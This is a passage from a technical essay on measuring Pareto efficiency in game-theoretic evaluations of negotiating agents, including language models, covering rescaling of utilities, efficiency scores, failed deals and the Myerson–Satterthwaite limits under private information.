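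If all players have the same number of actions, the chance of efficiency tends to 1 as the number of players grows, though it doesn't rise steadily. With two actions each, it is 0.889 for two players, 0.876 for three and 0.895 for four. In a large enough random game, agents that consider only their own payoffs will therefore nearly always pass the outcome version if they reach a pure equilibrium.

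Players who pass the test don't necessarily do well. *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs* (2020) shows that, in games with two actions per player, the average payoff per player approaches a fixed value at the best outcome, the best equilibrium and the worst equilibrium as the number of players grows. When payoffs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average payoff is about 0.67 at an equilibrium and about 0.82 at the best outcome.

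Taylor also compares types of two-player games in which each player has *m* actions. In zero-sum games, a pure equilibrium is always efficient. When both players receive identical payoffs, the probability that a pure equilibrium is efficient is (2*m* − 1)/*m*², which is 75% for two actions and 19% for ten. Players with identical payoffs can therefore get stuck at an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another outcome, so there can still be a lot for a test to detect.

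### Checks before the test

An evaluator who knows the payoffs can start by counting the outcomes that some other outcome Pareto-dominates. With 100 outcomes, this takes at most 9,900 comparisons. If lotteries are available, the evaluator must also count outcomes that only a lottery dominates. If almost no outcomes are dominated, almost any agent will pass. If many are, the game is more promising, but the evaluator still needs to know how often agents reach the dominated ones without trying to cooperate.

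A random agent provides a baseline for the test, as long as both use the same scoring rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, where only mutual defection is inefficient, two agents that choose by coin toss reach an efficient outcome 75% of the time, while two that play the equilibrium never do. But if the evaluator scores average payoffs over many rounds, the random pair fails in the version where mutual cooperation gives (2, 2), because it averages only (1.5, 1.5).

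If an agent passes a share *s* of trials and the random agent passes a share *r*, then (*s* − *r*)/(1 − *r*) is the fraction of the random agent's failures that the agent avoids. In the game with ten players and 100 deals, a random choice is efficient about 94% of the time, so a score of 97% means the agent avoids half of those failures. An evaluator should also run agents that maximize only their own payoffs. If they pass as often as the agent under test, the game doesn't distinguish cooperation from self-interest.

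Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai's cooperative–competitive, or coco, decomposition shows how much of a two-player game is conflict. Let *A* and *B* be the payoff tables of Players 1 and 2. The common-interest part, (*A* + *B*)/2, gives each player the average of the two payoffs at each outcome. The competitive part gives Player 1 (*A* − *B*)/2 and Player 2 (*B* − *A*)/2. Adding the two parts restores the original game.

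In the prisoner's dilemma, the common part is 2 for mutual cooperation, 1.5 when one player exploits the other and 1 for mutual defection. The competitive part runs from −1.5 to 1.5, a wider range than that of the common part. In Bach or Stravinsky, the common part runs from 0 to 1.5 and the competitive part only from −0.5 to 0.5. A game is constant-sum if its common part is constant, and the players' payoffs are identical if the competitive part is always zero.

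The decomposition assumes that the two players' utilities are measured in the same unit. If the evaluator multiplies Player 2's utilities by ten in the game of dividing 10 units, the common part is no longer constant, and the game appears to offer joint gains. The number of dominated outcomes is still zero, so the evaluator should count those first and use the decomposition only to describe the game.

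### Games with many players

The simplest remedy is to use fewer players, offer more deals, or build scenarios in which some deals are clearly worse for everyone. The test can then distinguish between agents again, but agents that score well may not do as well in situations that nobody designed to contain joint gains.

Another option is to count improvements open to a coalition, meaning deals that every member of some group prefers, whatever happens to the other players. In the game with ten players and 100 deals, an average deal has only 0.1 alternatives that all ten players prefer to it, 1.1 that at least nine prefer, 5.4 that at least eight prefer and 17 that at least seven prefer. Almost every deal therefore passes the test when all ten players must prefer the alternative, but very few pass when the required number drops by one or two.

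A coalition can gain at the expense of the players it leaves out, so its gain may not be a Pareto improvement. Coalition improvements can also cycle. If any two of three players can redivide 9 units, two of them can replace (3, 3, 3) with (4.5, 4.5, 0). The third can then offer one of them 5 and keep 4, and the player who now has nothing can make a similar offer. Some pair can always gain by changing the division, so no division passes a test that counts every coalition's improvements. The number of possible coalitions also grows quickly with the number of players, reaching 1,023 for ten. It makes sense to count only coalitions that the rules allow to act, such as a group with enough votes to pass a deal.

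The negotiation game in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury et al., 2026) shows why the choice of coalition matters. Five language-model agents negotiate over five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible packages. Each party privately scores the packages on a scale up to 100 and receives a fixed threshold value if the talks fail. A package passes if four of the five parties accept it. One party secretly prefers failure to every package because its threshold is above 100.

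No package is therefore a Pareto improvement on failure for all five parties, and a negotiation that collapses counts as efficient. The four honest parties, however, have enough votes to pass a package without the saboteur. In each scenario, between 7 and 10 packages meet all four of their thresholds. These are less than 1% of the total, so a random package almost never qualifies and the game passes the random-agent check for this coalition. The evaluator must decide that the fifth party's losses don't count, which is easy with a planted saboteur but harder when a dissenting party has a real stake.

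Sarker and colleagues ran sequences of 20 games with the same parties. In their main setting, agents with reasoning reached agreement in 47% of games when running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and in 41.5% when running xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning agreed in 99.5% of games, but their rate of agreements in which a party accepted less than its threshold was 67.8%. A high agreement rate can therefore hide losses as well as joint gains.

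The researchers then had the Gemini and Grok agents rate how far they trusted one another after each game and use the ratings in the next. By the fifth game, the honest agents ranked the saboteur as least trustworthy in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments in the main setting. This knowledge alone didn't significantly raise agreement. Explicit instructions on using the ratings raised it by up to 23 percentage points for Grok, in a setting with only one hard bargainer. Random trust ratings with the same instructions produced no significant change, which suggests the improvement depended on information about the saboteur.

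In around 90% of the failed Gemini games with trust ratings in the main setting, an honest party proposed a package that met all four thresholds, but another honest party rejected it along with the saboteur. The agent casting the deciding vote usually distrusted the saboteur, but its reasoning showed in only 0.8% of cases that it knew its vote was decisive. Each of these games is a missed joint gain if the criterion covers only the four honest parties, but its outcome is efficient if the criterion also covers the saboteur.

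## Scaling utilities and measuring the shortfall

An evaluator usually wants to know how far an agent's outcomes fall short of efficiency, as well as how often they do. The Pareto criterion alone doesn't measure the size of the shortfall. In the negotiation, D, worth (4, 4), and E, worth (8, 1), are both inefficient, and neither dominates the other. To rank them by shortfall, the evaluator has to choose units and zero points, which the criterion doesn't require.

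### What rescaling preserves

Replacing each player's utility *u*ᵢ with *a*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is positive, leaves the player's preferences unchanged. The set of efficient outcomes therefore stays the same, even if the constants differ between players.

An uneven stretch can change whether a lottery dominates an agreement. If B's value to Player 2 fell from 5 to 3 while A stayed at 2 and C at 6, Player 2 would still rank the agreements in the same order. But a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, worth (6, 3.6), would now dominate B.

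### Share of the maximum joint surplus

The most common efficiency score divides the players' total gain by the highest total gain available:

Σᵢ[*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *d*ᵢ] / max over *y* of Σᵢ[*u*ᵢ(*y*) − *d*ᵢ],

where *d*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff at the disagreement point. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, use this score for language models that negotiate business-school scenarios. The efficiency gap in M3-BENCH is 1 minus the same score if its baseline is the disagreement total.

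The highest total in the negotiation is 12, at A, so E scores 9/12 and D scores 8/12. If we multiply Player 2's utilities by 3, D is worth (4, 12) and E is worth (8, 3). The highest total is now 21, at B, so D scores 16/21 and E scores 11/21. The ranking has reversed, although neither player's preferences have changed.

Like the M3-BENCH gap, the score penalizes efficient outcomes such as B and C. *How to measure efficiency?* (Legrand and Touati, 2007) uses an example from computer networks to show how severe this penalty can be. In a two-user version, the available outcomes satisfy *u*₁/*M* + *u*₂ ≤ 1, because the first user gets *M* times as much utility from the shared resource as the second. If *M* is 100, the outcome that gives each user about 0.99 is efficient, but its total is only about 2% of the maximum. This share approaches zero as *M* grows.

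### Adding utilities after rescaling them to 0–1

An evaluator can remove the arbitrary units by giving each player's worst outcome a value of 0 and its best a value of 1:

*v*ᵢ(*x*) = [*u*ᵢ(*x*) − min *u*ᵢ] / [max *u*ᵢ − min *u*ᵢ].

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a tournament for negotiation software, expresses utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. *ChargingBoul* (2025), which describes one of the entrants, reports that ANAC's 2022 league judged agents on their own utility and on the sum of both agents' utilities.

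After this rescaling, the totals are 1.07 for D, 0.97 for E and 1.43 for B, the best. D therefore scores 0.74 and E scores 0.67, whatever the original units. The method assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally for every player, and it makes the score depend on outcomes that nobody would choose. If we add an agreement worth (0, −6), which no deal dominates, Player 2's range grows from 6 to 12. E then scores 0.83, D scores 0.74, and A replaces B as the agreement with the best total.

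The economist Kenneth Arrow criticized the method for this reason in 1951. In *Quantifying Inefficiency*, Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) avoid the problem by rescaling each player's utility over the Pareto frontier only. They average the rescaled utilities across players and define an outcome's inefficiency as how far its average falls below the highest possible average. Player 1's utilities on the frontier run from 0 to 10 and Player 2's from 2 to 6, so the inefficiency is 0 for B, 0.225 for D and 0.4 for E. Adding or removing dominated outcomes does not change the inefficiency of the others.

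They prove that, apart from the choice of a single overall unit, this is the only measure that satisfies six axioms. One axiom requires a lottery's inefficiency to be the average of the inefficiencies of its possible results, and another requires that the order of the players not matter. This is a strong argument for the measure if one wants to rank all outcomes by average welfare, but it assigns A and C a loss of 0.175 each even though both are efficient. The measure also depends heavily on the ends of the frontier. If C, which gives Player 1 nothing, were unavailable, D and E would both have a loss of 0.42.

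### Straight-line distance to the frontier

Legrand and Touati argue that a measure of Pareto inefficiency should refer to the whole frontier instead of one favoured point on it. Research on automated negotiation often does this with the ordinary straight-line distance. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) measures how far an agreement lies from the nearest efficient outcome *y*:

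min over efficient *y* of √(Σᵢ[*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*y*)]²).

If lotteries count as part of the frontier, D is 1.3 from it and E is 2.0. Tripling Player 2's utilities changes these distances to 3.0 and 3.6, so D is still closer, but rescaling can also reverse the order. For example, if lotteries are excluded, two new agreements worth (6, 4) and (4, 5) are at distances of 1 and 2 from B, the nearest efficient agreement to both. Tripling Player 2's utilities changes these distances to 3 and 2. Using 0–1 utilities fixes the units but makes the distances depend on each player's worst outcome again.

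The efficient point nearest to an agreement may not be a Pareto improvement on it. For example, an agreement worth (1, 5) is only 1.4 from C, but Player 1 would lose a unit of utility by moving to C. The only agreement that dominates (1, 5) is B, which is 5 away.

Distances are also hard to compare across games. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) lists the mean distance to the frontier for each of the eight scenarios in the 2011 ANAC final. It ranges from 0 in a scenario with three outcomes to 0.492 in one about groceries. An agent that finishes 0.1 from the frontier has done well in the grocery scenario, but no agent could miss the frontier in the three-outcome scenario.

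Computing the distance requires every player's utilities and the frontier. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) notes that finding the frontier can take a lot of computation. The largest scenario in the 2011 final had 390,625 possible outcomes.

### Ratios of gains

The Nash product multiplies the players' gains over the disagreement point instead of adding them. The score is the ratio

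Πᵢ[*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *d*ᵢ] / max over *y* of Πᵢ[*u*ᵢ(*y*) − *d*ᵢ].

Tripling one player's utilities triples both an outcome's product and the maximum product, so the ratio between them stays the same. Some bargaining solutions share this property. D's product is 16, E's is 8 and the maximum is about 30, so D's ratio is 0.53 and E's is 0.27.

The Nash ratio mixes the size of the gains with their division. C is efficient but scores 0, the same as no deal, because Player 1 gains nothing. The product is also positive when both players fall below the disagreement point. An outcome worth (−4, −4) has a product of 16, equal to D's, so an evaluator must first exclude outcomes that leave anyone worse off than no deal.

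The proportional measure looks only at gains that all players could have at once. It draws a ray from the disagreement point through the outcome, extends it to the frontier, and reports how far along the ray the outcome lies. Legrand and Touati discuss an equivalent formula, here written with gains over the disagreement point:

*F*(*x*) = max over *y* of minᵢ [*u*ᵢ(*y*) − *d*ᵢ] / [*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *d*ᵢ].

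*F* is the largest factor by which every player's gain could grow together, and the score is 1/*F*. The ray through D reaches the frontier at about (5.14, 5.14), which a lottery between B and C achieves, so D's score is 4/5.14, or about 0.78.

The ray through E does not reach the frontier. It ends at (10, 1.25), which is available only if players can discard utility, for example by taking A and destroying part of Player 2's gain. If they can, E scores 8/10, or 0.80. Both scores are the same in any units, because rescaling a player's utility multiplies that player's payoffs at the outcome and at the end of its ray by the same factor.

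The point (10, 1.25) is only weakly efficient, because A improves on it only for Player 2. It meets Crandall and Goodrich's looser definition, and the proportional measure likewise gives every such point a perfect score, even (10, 0.5). The evaluator therefore needs a separate dominance check, since an outcome can score 1 without being efficient.

Legrand and Touati prefer a stricter version that uses only the true frontier. For each efficient point, they take the largest ratio between that point's utility and the outcome's, in either direction and for any player, and then choose the point where this ratio is smallest. For D the ratio is 1.29, as before. For E the chosen point is A, which gives Player 2 twice as much, so the ratio is 2 and its inverse is 0.50. D now scores higher than E. The drawback is that small gains count heavily. Relative to A, an outcome worth (10, 0.02) loses less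 than 2 units for one player and nothing for the other, yet it scores 0.01.

The table compares D and E in the original units and after tripling Player 2's utilities, with lotteries allowed.

| Measure | D | E | D, tripled | E, tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum surplus | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Straight-line distance (lower is better) | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Share of maximum after 0–1 rescaling | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
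| Gonczarowski and Segev's loss (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratio of Nash products | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Proportional measure | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Inverse of Legrand and Touati's ratio | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The last five measures don't depend on the units, but they still rank the outcomes differently, so the evaluator still has to decide what to measure.

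### The choice of zero point

Scores that divide one gain by another depend on the baseline from which the gains are measured. If we add 100 to every payoff in the negotiation and forget to subtract the new disagreement point, D's share of the maximum total rises from 67% to 98%.

A real change in the disagreement point can reverse a ranking. Suppose Player 1 has an outside offer worth 3, so the disagreement point is (3, 0). On the proportional measure, D now scores 0.76 and E scores 0.71, whereas E scored higher before. C is also excluded, because it would leave Player 1 worse off than no deal. NegMAS, a software library for automated negotiation, has a function that removes such points from the frontier. The library also computes some of its reference points twice, with and without subtracting what each party gets if the talks fail.

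In games without bargaining, the evaluator has to choose the zero point. In Bach or Stravinsky, two friends who each choose a concert by coin toss average 0.75 each, and their highest possible combined payoff is 3. If zero is the payoff for going to different concerts, the pair achieves 50% of the maximum surplus. But each friend can guarantee an average of 2/3 by randomizing in the right proportions. If the evaluator uses these security levels as the zero point, the same play scores 10%.

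### The tolerance around the frontier

Computed utilities contain rounding errors and assigned utilities are often rough, so most tests count outcomes close enough to the frontier as efficient. If a test uses a fixed tolerance, its result can depend on the units of utility. Suppose an outcome passes unless another makes every player better off by more than 1.5. D passes because no alternative gives both players that much more. If we triple Player 2's utilities, B improves on D by 2 for Player 1 and 3 for Player 2, so D fails.

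A relative tolerance avoids this problem. For example, a test can accept an outcome unless another outcome increases every player's gain by more than 10%. This test applies a cutoff to the proportional measure, so it also accepts weakly efficient outcomes.

Tolerances vary widely. The NegMAS default is 10⁻¹², which can only absorb rounding errors. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a benchmark in which language models act as buyers and sellers, and marks a band of 0.05 around the frontier in normalized utilities. That figure needs a definition, because the band includes deals that waste up to 5% of the surplus if 0.05 refers to the players' total, but up to about 7% if it is a straight-line distance.

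### Failed deals

An evaluator can score a failed negotiation at the disagreement point, leave it out or apply a penalty, and the choice can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent reaches B in half its negotiations and no deal in the rest, while another always reaches D. The first averages 0.92 of the maximum surplus if the evaluator leaves out failures, but 0.46 if it scores them at the disagreement point. The second averages 0.67 either way.

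Failed negotiations can easily dominate an average Pareto distance. In a tournament reported in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies*, an agent called HardlinerParty reached agreement in 49.6% of sessions and had an average distance of 0.507. Two agents that agreed in 96.4% of sessions had average distances of 0.046 and 0.047. HardlinerParty's average utility was 0.496, so if failures counted as 0, it got the maximum utility of 1 whenever it made a deal. Its high average distance probably came almost entirely from the sessions that ended without a deal.

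*Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) separates these effects by measuring distance only for agreements, reporting the share of negotiations that succeed, and averaging an agent's utility both over all its negotiations and over the successful ones. These figures together are more informative than any single average.

Penalties and bonuses add the designer's judgement about how bad a failure is. In AgenticPay's main score, a first-round deal that leaves one side with no gain earns 20 points out of 100, whether the other side gets the whole surplus or nothing. A failed negotiation loses about 2.6 points. The bonus for agreeing makes sense if a deal has value beyond its terms, but it means the score no longer measures only the shortfall.

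If no possible agreement would make both players better off than no deal, walking away is the right result. The maximum surplus is then zero, and the share of it that they capture is undefined. Zhu and colleagues use one such scenario to screen out models that agree anyway. An evaluator should count such scenarios separately.

### When utilities can be added

Money can justify adding utilities if every extra dollar raises each player's utility by the same amount, the players can pay one another, and the limits on payments do not bind. Then any outcome with less than the maximum total is inefficient, because the players could move to the maximum and use a payment to share the increase.

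If the negotiation's payoffs were in dollars and the players could pay each other, they could choose A and have Player 1 pay Player 2 $3. The result, (7, 5), would dominate B. The frontier would become the straight line on which the payoffs total 12, and the share of the maximum surplus would correctly measure how far an outcome falls short of it. Without payments, B is efficient, so its score of 11/12 is misleading because it suggests a shortfall.

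AgenticPay comes close to this case. Its buyers and sellers have utilities in dollars, and the price cancels out of their sum, so only the other terms of a contract, such as delivery or the length of a lease, can change the total. A larger total means that the gains are large enough to compensate everyone, even if a dollar doesn't matter equally to a rich buyer and a poor seller. Whether anyone actually receives compensation depends on how the gains are divided.

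Utilities can also be added when they share a physical unit. Gonczarowski and Segev give the example of total driving time in a road network, where everyone's loss is already in minutes. A planner who adds the minutes still has to decide that a minute of one driver's time counts as much as a minute of another's.

For divisible goods without money, the economist Gérard Debreu proposed measuring the smallest fraction of the total resources that could give everyone their current utility. Suppose Player 1 wants only apples, Player 2 wants only oranges, and they split ten of each equally. Half the fruit would have been enough, so the coefficient is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 however we rescale the utilities, but *When Do Markets Work?* (2026) notes that a gap in welfare changes. The coefficient measures wasted resources, though, which may not correspond to lost welfare. *Individual and Collective Welfare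 in Risk Sharing with Many States* (2024) shows that in an economy with many possible future states, even 10% waste may leave little room to improve welfare.

Many benchmarks assign a language model its payoffs. Liu and colleagues write each agent's preferences into its system prompt, the instructions it receives before the negotiation. Zhu and colleagues calculate payoffs with utility functions that come with each scenario. Scores based on these payoffs measure how well the model serves the interests assigned to it, and may not reflect anything the model itself values. Part of a shortfall may also come from the model misunderstanding its instructions or making arithmetic mistakes.

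Adding the points also assumes that a point for one role is worth as much as a point for another. Giving every role a maximum of 100 doesn't justify that assumption, because this is a form of 0–1 rescaling, in which the designer's choice of best and worst outcomes sets the exchange rate between roles' points.

### What to disclose and what to check

A report that gives an efficiency score should state:

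- where each player's utilities come from, and any rescaling, including the set of outcomes that fixed the range;
- the disagreement point and the reason for choosing it;
- whether the frontier includes lotteries, payments or discarded utility, and the tolerance around it;
- the exact formula, how it treats failed deals and how it averages across games.

An evaluation should also report each player's average gain, because most of these scores hide or distort how the gains are divided. If payoffs are in money and players can pay each other, the share of the maximum surplus is the natural main score. Otherwise, the proportional measure is a reasonable choice, together with a dominance check to catch outcomes that are only weakly efficient.

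The most useful sensitivity check for any score that adds utilities is to multiply one player's utilities by a range of factors *k*, say from 1/3 to 3, and recompute the ranking. The totals for D and E become 4 + 4*k* and 8 + *k*, so D overtakes E when *k* exceeds 4/3. A report can include this crossover point. For other scores, the evaluator can move the disagreement point or change the treatment of failed deals.

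Liu and colleagues ran a related check by rescoring the same contracts with different weights on the non-price terms and with diminishing returns. The gap between proprietary and openly available models persisted, but the order of the best models sometimes changed. This check doesn't replace a test of the units, because it changed the preferences after agents had negotiated under the original ones. If two agents swap places within the range of scaling factors the evaluator considers plausible, the report should leave them unranked and publish both players' gains for each.

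## Setting the benchmark when agents have private information

The efficiency scores described so far compare an outcome with a frontier that the evaluator computes from both players' utilities, but each player usually knows only their own. A buyer who would pay up to 0.6 and a seller who would accept 0.4 could both gain by trading, but if neither knows the other's figure, they may both bargain sensibly and still fail to reach a deal. An evaluator who sees both figures records a missed gain. That alone doesn't show that either agent is uncooperative, because no bargaining rules let self-interested agents with private information realize every joint gain.

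### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a seller and a buyer of one indivisible object. They assume that the seller's cost *c* (the least it would accept) and the buyer's value *v* are independent, that each has positive probability density over an interval, and that the two intervals overlap. Each player knows its own figure and the distribution of the other's, and cares only about its expected gain in money. Nobody outside the deal provides a subsidy. Under these conditions, no mechanism has all three of the following properties:

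- Incentive compatibility: reporting its true figure is a player's best response if the other player is honest too.
- Individual rationality: each player, knowing its own figure, expects to do at least as well as with no trade.
- Ex post efficiency: the object changes hands whenever *v* exceeds *c*, and never when *c* exceeds *v*.

A mechanism here is a set of rules that turns the players' reports into a trade and a payment. The theorem also covers haggling and any other bargaining game because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any game, a coordinator could ask both players for their figures and then make the moves they would have made themselves. Neither player could gain by lying to the coordinator, because it could then also have gained by playing differently in the original game, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

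The idea of the proof is easiest to follow when *v* and *c* are both uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose a mechanism always trades when *v* > *c*. A buyer who reports *w* then gets the object with probability *w*, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. Let *U*(*v*) be the expected gain of an honest buyer with value *v*. If this buyer understates its value as *w*, it gets what an honest buyer with value *w* would get, plus an extra *v* − *w* whenever it receives the object. Honesty is a best response only if

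*U*(*v*) ≥ *U*(*w*) + *w*(*v* − *w*).

If we apply this in many small steps from 0 to *v*, we get *U*(*v*) ≥ *v*²/2, because a buyer with value 0 must have an expected payoff of at least 0. The average of *v*²/2 over all buyers is 1/6. By the same argument, a seller with cost *c* must have an expected payoff of at least (1 − *c*)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Keeping both players honest therefore requires an average total payoff of at least 1/3, but the trades create an average gain of only 1/6.

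A broker could cover the difference by charging the buyer *c* and paying the seller *v*. Neither player's report would affect its own price, so neither would gain by lying, but the broker would lose *v* − *c* on every trade. Its average loss would be 1/6, which is also the smallest subsidy that would make full efficiency possible. For other distributions, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest subsidy is

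∫ *F*₁(*t*)[1 − *F*₂(*t*)] d*t*,

where *F*₁(*t*) is the probability that the cost is below *t*, *F*₂(*t*) is the probability that the value is below *t*, and *t* runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest possible cost. The integral is positive whenever the intervals overlap.

An evaluator should check these conditions before excusing a missed trade, since many test scenarios don't meet them. If costs lie between 0 and 0.4 and values between 0.6 and 1, a fixed price of 0.5 achieves every gain from trade. The theorem also may not apply when there are only a few possible values. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, with equal probabilities. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing is voluntary and fully efficient, and neither side gains by lying. *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a section of an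 economics textbook, adds that correlated information or a divisible good can change the result. With many buyers and sellers, trade becomes almost fully efficient, according to the literature reviewed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*.

### The best attainable result in the uniform case

If full efficiency is unattainable, the natural benchmark is the incentive-compatible and individually rational mechanism with the largest expected surplus. In the uniform case, inducing honest reports requires leaving the buyer an average surplus of 1 − *v* per trade and the seller an average of *c*. The gains from trade must cover both amounts, so the average of *v* − *c* over all trades must be at least the average of 1 − (*v* − *c*), and therefore at least 1/2.

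The average gain over all worthwhile trades is only 1/3, short of the required 1/2, so the mechanism must exclude some of them. Excluding the trades with the smallest gains loses the least. If trade occurs only when *v* − *c* is at least *g*, the average gain per trade is *g* + (1 − *g*)/3, which reaches 1/2 when *g* is 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no mechanism does better than this rule. They also show that a broker maximizing its own profit would require a gap of 1/2.

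| | Every worthwhile trade | Best attainable | Profit-maximizing broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap that leads to trade | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Probability of trade | 1/2 | 9/32 | 1/8 |
| Average gain per trade | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Expected surplus | 1/6 | 9/64 | 1/12 |
| Share of the full surplus | 100% | 84% | 50% |

The best attainable mechanism misses 44% (7/16) of the worthwhile trades but only 16% of the surplus, because the trades it misses are worth 0.12 on average. Counting missed deals therefore makes the failure look much larger than adding up missed gains does. The last column shows that when a test runs through a marketplace or mediator with its own interests, the intermediary may be responsible for much of the shortfall.

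Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* analyses a simple double auction that achieves the 84%. The buyer and seller each submit a sealed price, and they trade at the average of the two if the buyer's price is at least the seller's. In one equilibrium of the uniform case, the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12, so they trade exactly when *v* − *c* is at least 1/4.

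The buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.483 and the seller with a cost of 0.4 asks 0.517, so they don't trade and forgo a gain of 0.2. Bidding 0.6 would have secured this trade, but it would also have raised the price whenever the seller asked little enough for the lower bid to succeed. If the seller follows the equilibrium, bidding 0.6 lowers this buyer's expected gain by a quarter, from 0.061 to 0.046.

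The 84% limit applies to agents that misstate their values whenever doing so benefits them. Two agents that always bid honestly in the double auction would realize every gain, so a pair can beat the benchmark through honesty, though other partners might exploit them. But the double auction has many equilibria, some far less efficient than the linear one. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which people captured a large portion of the gains and behaved in ways broadly consistent with the linear strategies.

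Language models don't reliably follow the theory even where it is simplest. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two models, each in 30 trials of an auction where bidding one's true value is always optimal. One model bid its true value in every trial, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were usually close. All the auctions ended efficiently, so the outcomes didn't reveal the difference.

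The benchmark also depends on the distributions of value and cost. A test designer chooses these and should tell the agents what they are. An evaluator using field data has to infer them. Larsen, in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, estimated or bounded the distributions behind about 265,000 negotiations over wholesale used cars before comparing real bargaining with the theoretical frontier.

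### Three stages at which to judge efficiency

In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compare six concepts of efficiency. They vary the stage at which one evaluates the players' welfare, and whether one takes account of the players' incentives to misstate what they know. A player's private information is called its type, and a decision rule specifies an outcome for every combination of types. One rule improves on another at each stage as follows:

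- Ex ante, before anyone knows their type: every player's expected utility, averaged over all types, is at least as high, and somebody's is higher.
- Interim, when each player knows only its own type: the same holds for every type of every player.
- Ex post, when everybody knows all the types: the same holds at every combination of types.

An ex post improvement is also an interim improvement, which is also an ex ante improvement (if every type has positive probability). Ex ante efficiency is therefore the most demanding standard when there are no incentive constraints. When there are, the comparison includes only rules under which agents would report honestly, which are usually the only rules they could have used.

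Whether the double auction is efficient depends on the stage at which it is judged. It is inefficient ex post, because a buyer who values the good at 0.6 and a seller who values it at 0.4 don't trade. At the interim stage, it is efficient once incentive constraints are taken into account. A rule that made some types better off and none worse off would raise expected surplus, and no incentive-compatible rule that players accept voluntarily can do that.

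The double auction is again inefficient ex ante, before the players learn their types. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe earlier mechanisms by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet that achieve full efficiency with honest reporting and no subsidy, but leave some types worse off than if they hadn't traded. In the uniform case, a contract to use one such mechanism gives a buyer with value *v* an expected gain of *v*²/2 − 1/12, so a buyer who already knows that its value is below 0.41 would refuse to sign. But before learning their types, both players would sign, because each expects 1/12, or 0.083, from the contract and only 0.070 from the double auction. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studies how this timing of commitment limits what contracts can achieve.

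For most tests of artificial agents, the interim standard with incentive constraints is the right one, because each agent learns its private values before its first message. The ex ante standard suits a developer who controls both agents, or parties who choose a negotiation protocol before they know what they will negotiate over. The ex post standard measures how much the pair lost because their information was private, and it is fair to the agents only if they could have learned each other's types. Hahn and Yannelis, in *Efficiency and incentive compatibility in differential information economies*, further distinguish efficiency standards by whether agents act on their own information, on what is common knowledge, or on everything they know between them. An evaluator who draws the frontier from both agents' utilities implicitly assumes that they pool all their information.

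### Delay, refusal and costly conflict

Agents that can't prove their types can sometimes reveal them by giving up some of their payoff. Suppose a seller has a cost of 0, the buyer's value is either 10 or 4, and each round of delay reduces a deal's worth by 10%. A buyer with a value of 4 can't get a low price just by stating its value, because a buyer with a value of 10 would make the same statement.

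The seller can offer a price of 6 now or 2 after seven rounds. A buyer with a value of 10 gains 4 by buying now and only about 3.8 by waiting, so it buys now, while a buyer with a value of 4 waits. A six-round delay would be too short, because the high-value buyer would then gain about 4.3 by waiting. The seven-round delay reduces the joint gain from trade with the low-value buyer from 4 to 1.9. To an evaluator who knows both types, the low-value buyer seems to have refused to trade for seven rounds without reason, but its refusal makes its claim of a low value credible.

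The arrangement works only if the seller can commit to it. Once the buyer has refused a price of 6, the seller would like to offer 2 immediately, and a buyer with a value of 10 who expects this would refuse 6 too. The seller's temptation to cut the price often keeps delay short in theoretical models of bargaining, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that every long negotiation is a sensible exchange of signals.

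Political scientists explain some wars in the same way. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, observes that war is always inefficient ex post if both sides bear some cost, since both would have preferred the same settlement without the fighting. He argues that a lack of information can explain war only if states also have a reason to misrepresent what they know, because otherwise they could share it.

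A dispute over a territory worth 100 illustrates his model. State A chooses how much of it to take, and State B either accepts this or fights. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which costs A 10 and costs B either 10 or 40 with equal probability. Only B knows its own cost. War is therefore worth 40 or 10 to B. If A takes 60, B accepts in either case. If A takes 90, B accepts only if its cost is high, and otherwise they fight and A gets 40 on average. Taking 90 gives A an average of 65, so A prefers it to a certain 60, and war breaks out half the time. Each war wastes 20, and in those cases A would have been better off taking 60.

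B could announce that its cost is low, but A would learn nothing from this because B would want A to believe it whether or not it was true. Fearon lists actions that can carry information because they are costly, such as mobilizing troops, building weapons or making a public threat that would be embarrassing to abandon. He also identifies a separate cause of war, which is that states may be unable to commit to a settlement. Better information wouldn't solve that problem, so an evaluator who finds a missed gain should check whether the agents could have made a binding agreement.

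### Auditing language models against a Bayesian benchmark

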